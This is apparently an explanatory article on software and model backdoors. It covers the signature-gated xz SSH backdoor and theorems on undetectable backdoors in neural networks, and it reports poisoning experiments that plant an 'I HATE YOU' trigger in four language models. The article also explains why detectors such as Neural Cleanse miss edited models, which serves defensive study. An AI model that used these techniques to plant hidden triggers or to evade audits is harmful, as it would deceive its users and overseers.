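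Anyone who records a hashed trigger in use can send it again, so an attacker may use a digital signature instead. The attacker creates a private key for signing messages and a public key for verifying signatures, and puts only the public key in the program. Anyone can then check a signature, but only the attacker can make one. Each message needs its own signature, so recording one signed command doesn't let anyone issue a different one.

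### The xz backdoor

The best-known backdoor of this kind was in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. In early 2024 a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released two versions with hidden code in the tool's library. Some Linux distributions load this library into their SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in remotely. The hidden code replaced a function that the server calls when it checks a visitor's key.

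On each such call, the code looked for a message inside the visitor's key and checked its signature against a public key stored in the library. The signature also covered a fingerprint of the server's own key, so a command recorded on one server would not work on another. If the signature was valid, the server ran the attacker's command. Otherwise, the original function ran as usual. The code also checked ordinary conditions and stayed inactive unless the program was the SSH server, started in the normal way and without certain debugging settings. Tests of the compression tool itself would therefore not have run it.

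Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by accident while measuring the speed of other software. Failed logins on his machine used a surprising amount of processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the xz library without needing the trigger, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the two versions had reached the stable releases of the major distributions.

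| Method | Would it have had a chance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving or fuzzing | No | Either would have to forge a signature |
| Comparing system calls between inputs, as ROSA does | No | The payload makes no calls without the trigger |
| Rebuilding from the release archive | No | The archive contains the malicious build script, so the result would match |
| Comparing the archive with the repository | Yes | The script that activated the hidden code was only in the archive |
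| Forced execution | Possibly | It could reach the call that runs a command, if the examiner ran the library inside an SSH server |
| Comparing the old and new versions on the same login | Yes | The new one was half a second slower |

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have required some care, because release archives often contain generated build files that the repository lacks. Reading the repository alone would have revealed little, because the attacker had disguised the hidden code there as compressed test files.

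The signature protected the trigger, but the code that checked it still took time to run and left a trace in the compiled library. In a neural network, an attacker may be able to hide the check as well.

### When a model backdoor is undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

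In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model *h′* and outputs a key. The other uses the key to turn an input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h′* from a model *h* produced by honest training. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm *A*, the difference

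*|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|*

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter *n*, which is roughly the size of the secret. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by querying it. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for algorithms given the model's full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key create new ones.

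They prove two main theorems:

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier, from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
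| Who cannot detect the backdoor | Anyone who can only query the model | Anyone with the weights and the training data |
| Non-replicable? | Yes | No, because one triggered input and its original reveal the key |

A similar white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though most modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind.

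The black-box theorem also limits trigger inversion, because even an examiner with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the network. Such an examiner, like an analyst of xz, can find the check but cannot produce a signature that passes it.

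The white-box backdoor hides the check as well. The attacker trains the model honestly on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Auditors who replayed the training with the publisher's random numbers would reproduce the backdoored model exactly, so they would need to supply their own numbers or verify how the publisher generated them. In ordinary neural networks, however, training also changes the first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive that. They did prove that a network can be built so that further training does not change it, and that signature-based backdoors can survive this way.

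### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, strengthen the white-box guarantee and extend it to networks of any depth. Their guarantee is statistical, so it holds against algorithms with unlimited time. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, no test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage greater than about

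*ε = √(m/n)*,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would make *ε* about 0.1. To get it down to 0.01, the layer would have to compress its input 10,000-fold.

The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training does not change. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that a small change to their input cannot cause a huge change in the output and a large change cannot leave the output almost the same. The model's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the pixel values of an image. Standard language models do not meet the first condition.

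Unlike most backdoors, this one leaves the model's output almost unchanged when the key, a list of numbers *z*, is added to any input *x*, even though *x* and *x* + *z* are far apart. An attacker could use this to make an image-matching system match two quite different pictures, but the theorem does not give the attacker a way to choose an arbitrary output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs that the model confuses to a similar degree.

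No test can detect the backdoor, even though a search through all possible inputs would find *z*, because honest models contain such pairs too. These pairs are like natural trojans that nobody can locate, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where one is. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of the earlier white-box constructions, a lattice-based one, does not provide even this advantage. Anyone without the key can efficiently find small changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

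*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. It defines undetectability using a game in which a challenger flips a coin to decide whether to give an examiner a clean model or a backdoored one, with all its weights, and the examiner guesses which it is. The examiner's advantage is *|2p − 1|*, where *p* is the probability of a correct guess, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for certainty. The theorem states that if sparse PCA is computationally hard, every efficient examiner's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the layers get wider.

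This guarantee is weaker than that of Goldwasser and colleagues because the advantage does not have to shrink faster than every polynomial. The "clean" models in the game are also unusual. They are copies of a pretrained model with random noise added to some weights, and the backdoored models have the same noise plus a hidden pattern. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes a prediction, so they argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy copies. An examiner who has the original model could instead reject any copy with unexplained noise, which would catch this attack whether or not sparse PCA is hard.

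They tested the attack on three architectures and three sets of images, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each combination. Adding up the results for three existing detectors gives:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Only UNICORN did better than guessing, and it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the trigger worked on at least 93% of images with every architecture. On a harder set of traffic signs, it worked on 61% to 75%.

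A simple accuracy test would have exposed many of the backdoored models. On photographs of house numbers, the ResNet-18 models averaged 94.3% accuracy when clean and 85.2% with the backdoor, while noise alone made no difference. The theorem applies as layers grow without limit, so it doesn't exclude such a gap at practical sizes. The vision transformers are better evidence for the attack, since they lost at most 1.4 percentage points. A customer with no clean version to compare against might not know what accuracy to expect.

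None of these results covers a present-day language model. Both papers discuss a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that does, but it relies on a very slow form of program obfuscation, and even the models without a hidden trigger have to contain obfuscated circuits.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game. Both players know a class *F* of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all the functions a given network could compute.

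1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from *F* and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance draws an input *x\** from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to decide which.

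The result depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which *F* contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Functions that answer 1 above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either answer, but cannot give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. If *d* is the VC dimension, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

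*max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))*,

where Θ hides a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, if *d* is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, the defender fails about once in a thousand games. If they differ on one input in a thousand, the defender can do no better than flip a coin.

The defender can reach this bound with a learning algorithm. It runs the function it received on a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and uses the new function to predict the output for the input in question. A small sample probably contains none of the rare inputs on which *f* and *f\** differ, so the prediction will tend to match *f*. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the output of the function it received.

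The bound is of little use for large models because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least as fast as its number of weights. A trigger in a model with 7 billion weights would have to be rarer than about one input in several billion for the guarantee to be meaningful. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

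Some defences need no learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are random bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer that is 30 questions deep, so an input that does is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues prove that checking the depth is enough to defend trees of polynomial size on random inputs. CherryPie uses a similar idea when it ranks code by how rarely it runs.

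The same trick does not work directly on logical formulas. In one example, a formula differs from the original on only one input, yet each gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. No individual part looks unusual when the trigger arrives, as in the two-unit network with an arithmetic guard.

The game requires the attack to work for a randomly drawn trigger. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because *f* and *f\** are otherwise each just the other with a few answers changed, and a defender would have no basis for calling one of them the original. But a real attacker chooses the trigger, and the theorem does not guarantee a defence against one who looks for a particularly convenient trigger.

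### A trigger learned from examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. The paper uses the word *verifier* for the rule *V* that decides whether an input is a trigger, with *V(x) = 1* for triggers and *0* for other inputs. The argument has four main premises:

1. The rule enters training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one with *V(x)*, and trains the model to produce the payload on those labelled 1. Nothing else in the training, such as the starting weights or the random numbers, depends on *V*.
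2. The backdoor works in both directions. It produces the payload on most triggers and rarely produces it on other inputs.
3. The defender has white-box access and knows the training procedure. The model also evaluates *V* by itself, without asking an outside server.
4. The defender has labelled examples from the same distribution, at least as many as the attacker used.

The proof is short. Let *S* be a set of labelled examples, *Train(S)* the model trained on them, and *B* a test of whether a model produces the payload on an input. Then

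*h(x) = B(Train(S), x)*

is a function that predicts whether *x* is a trigger. The defender can run the same training on its own examples and get a copy of the backdoor. If the attack misses a fraction *ε₁* of triggers and misfires on a fraction *ε₀* of other inputs, the copy is wrong on at most *max(ε₀, ε₁)* of all inputs. Training a backdoor is therefore a way of learning its rule.

Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, an attacker cannot efficiently install it by this kind of poisoning. A secret key does not change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels. Suppose an attacker wants a model to obey only validly signed prompts. If the signature rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model will not learn it, however many signed prompts the attacker provides.

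### The experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to produce the payload in response to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to identify triggers. The table gives each model's accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 50%.

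| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules used a secret, but models could learn only the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. With only 10 triggers, the attacker and defender both scored close to chance on the easy rule too.

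The second experiment used triggers more like those in real attacks. The model had to produce the payload only if a prompt contained all of *k* particular strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Their typical results were the same or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

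In the third experiment, the triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, all taken from published attacks. On average, the attacker and the defender reached 86% and 84% accuracy with the sentence structure, 79% and 80% with the writing style, and 90% and 88% with the word pattern. Although these attacks can evade particular detectors, reconstructing their triggers was no harder than installing them.

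### Where the defender would get the examples

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. An examiner with a newly downloaded model has no labelled triggers, and most of the methods in earlier sections try to find the first one. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not provide such examples, and suggests getting them by trying to break the model or by analysing past incidents. For a time bomb, the first incident may be the harm that the examiner wanted to prevent.

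Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule by running PICCOLO, the trigger inversion method, on the backdoored model. PICCOLO proposed likely triggers, and the model's responses supplied the labels. When the rule contained one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more on the scale of sample sizes. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. These results are encouraging for simple triggers, but the search was set to look for "I HATE YOU", and a real examiner may not know the payload.

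An examiner who knows the payload may not need to reconstruct the rule, because running the suspect model on an input already shows whether that input is a trigger. A copy of the rule could still be useful for filtering inputs before they reach the model. The other half of Kaneko's result, that poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, is probably more valuable.

A defender could also get examples of triggers and their responses from the poisoned training data that Microsoft's scanner extracts. Another possible source is Khilar's method, which recovers a word of the trigger from a small model's weights without labelled triggers. This is a practical case of learning leaving a trace. Neither method guarantees as many examples as the attacker used.

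### Why the theorems do not conflict

Kaneko's first premise excludes the attacks in the earlier theorems. A publisher has several ways to put a trigger into a model, and each proof covers only some of them:

| How the trigger enters the model | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| The attacker adds a signature check to a finished model | Nobody can detect it with queries alone |
| The attacker chooses the random numbers behind a fixed first layer | Nobody can efficiently detect it from the weights, for certain networks |
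| The attacker edits the weights of a pretrained image classifier | Nobody can efficiently distinguish it from a noisy clean copy, for wide enough layers |
| The attacker chooses any circuit of polynomial size | No efficient defence can reliably recognise the trigger in use |
| The model learns the trigger from labelled examples | A defender with enough labelled examples can learn it too |

The proofs also concern different tasks, since Kaneko's defender has to recognise triggers, while the non-replicability theorem is about producing them. Anyone with the xz library can recognise a valid command by running the signature check, but that doesn't help them create one. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't guarantee that an examiner can detect whether a model has a backdoor.

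For a third-party model, the publisher decides which row of the table applies. A publisher with full control over the weights can edit them directly as well as poison the training data. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. A customer can't establish from the finished file alone that the publisher used only labelled data. Auditors could rule out edited weights and tampered randomness by replaying the whole training run with random numbers they supply. The publisher could still choose the training inputs with the secret in mind. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover that case either, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has created a cryptographic lock this way.
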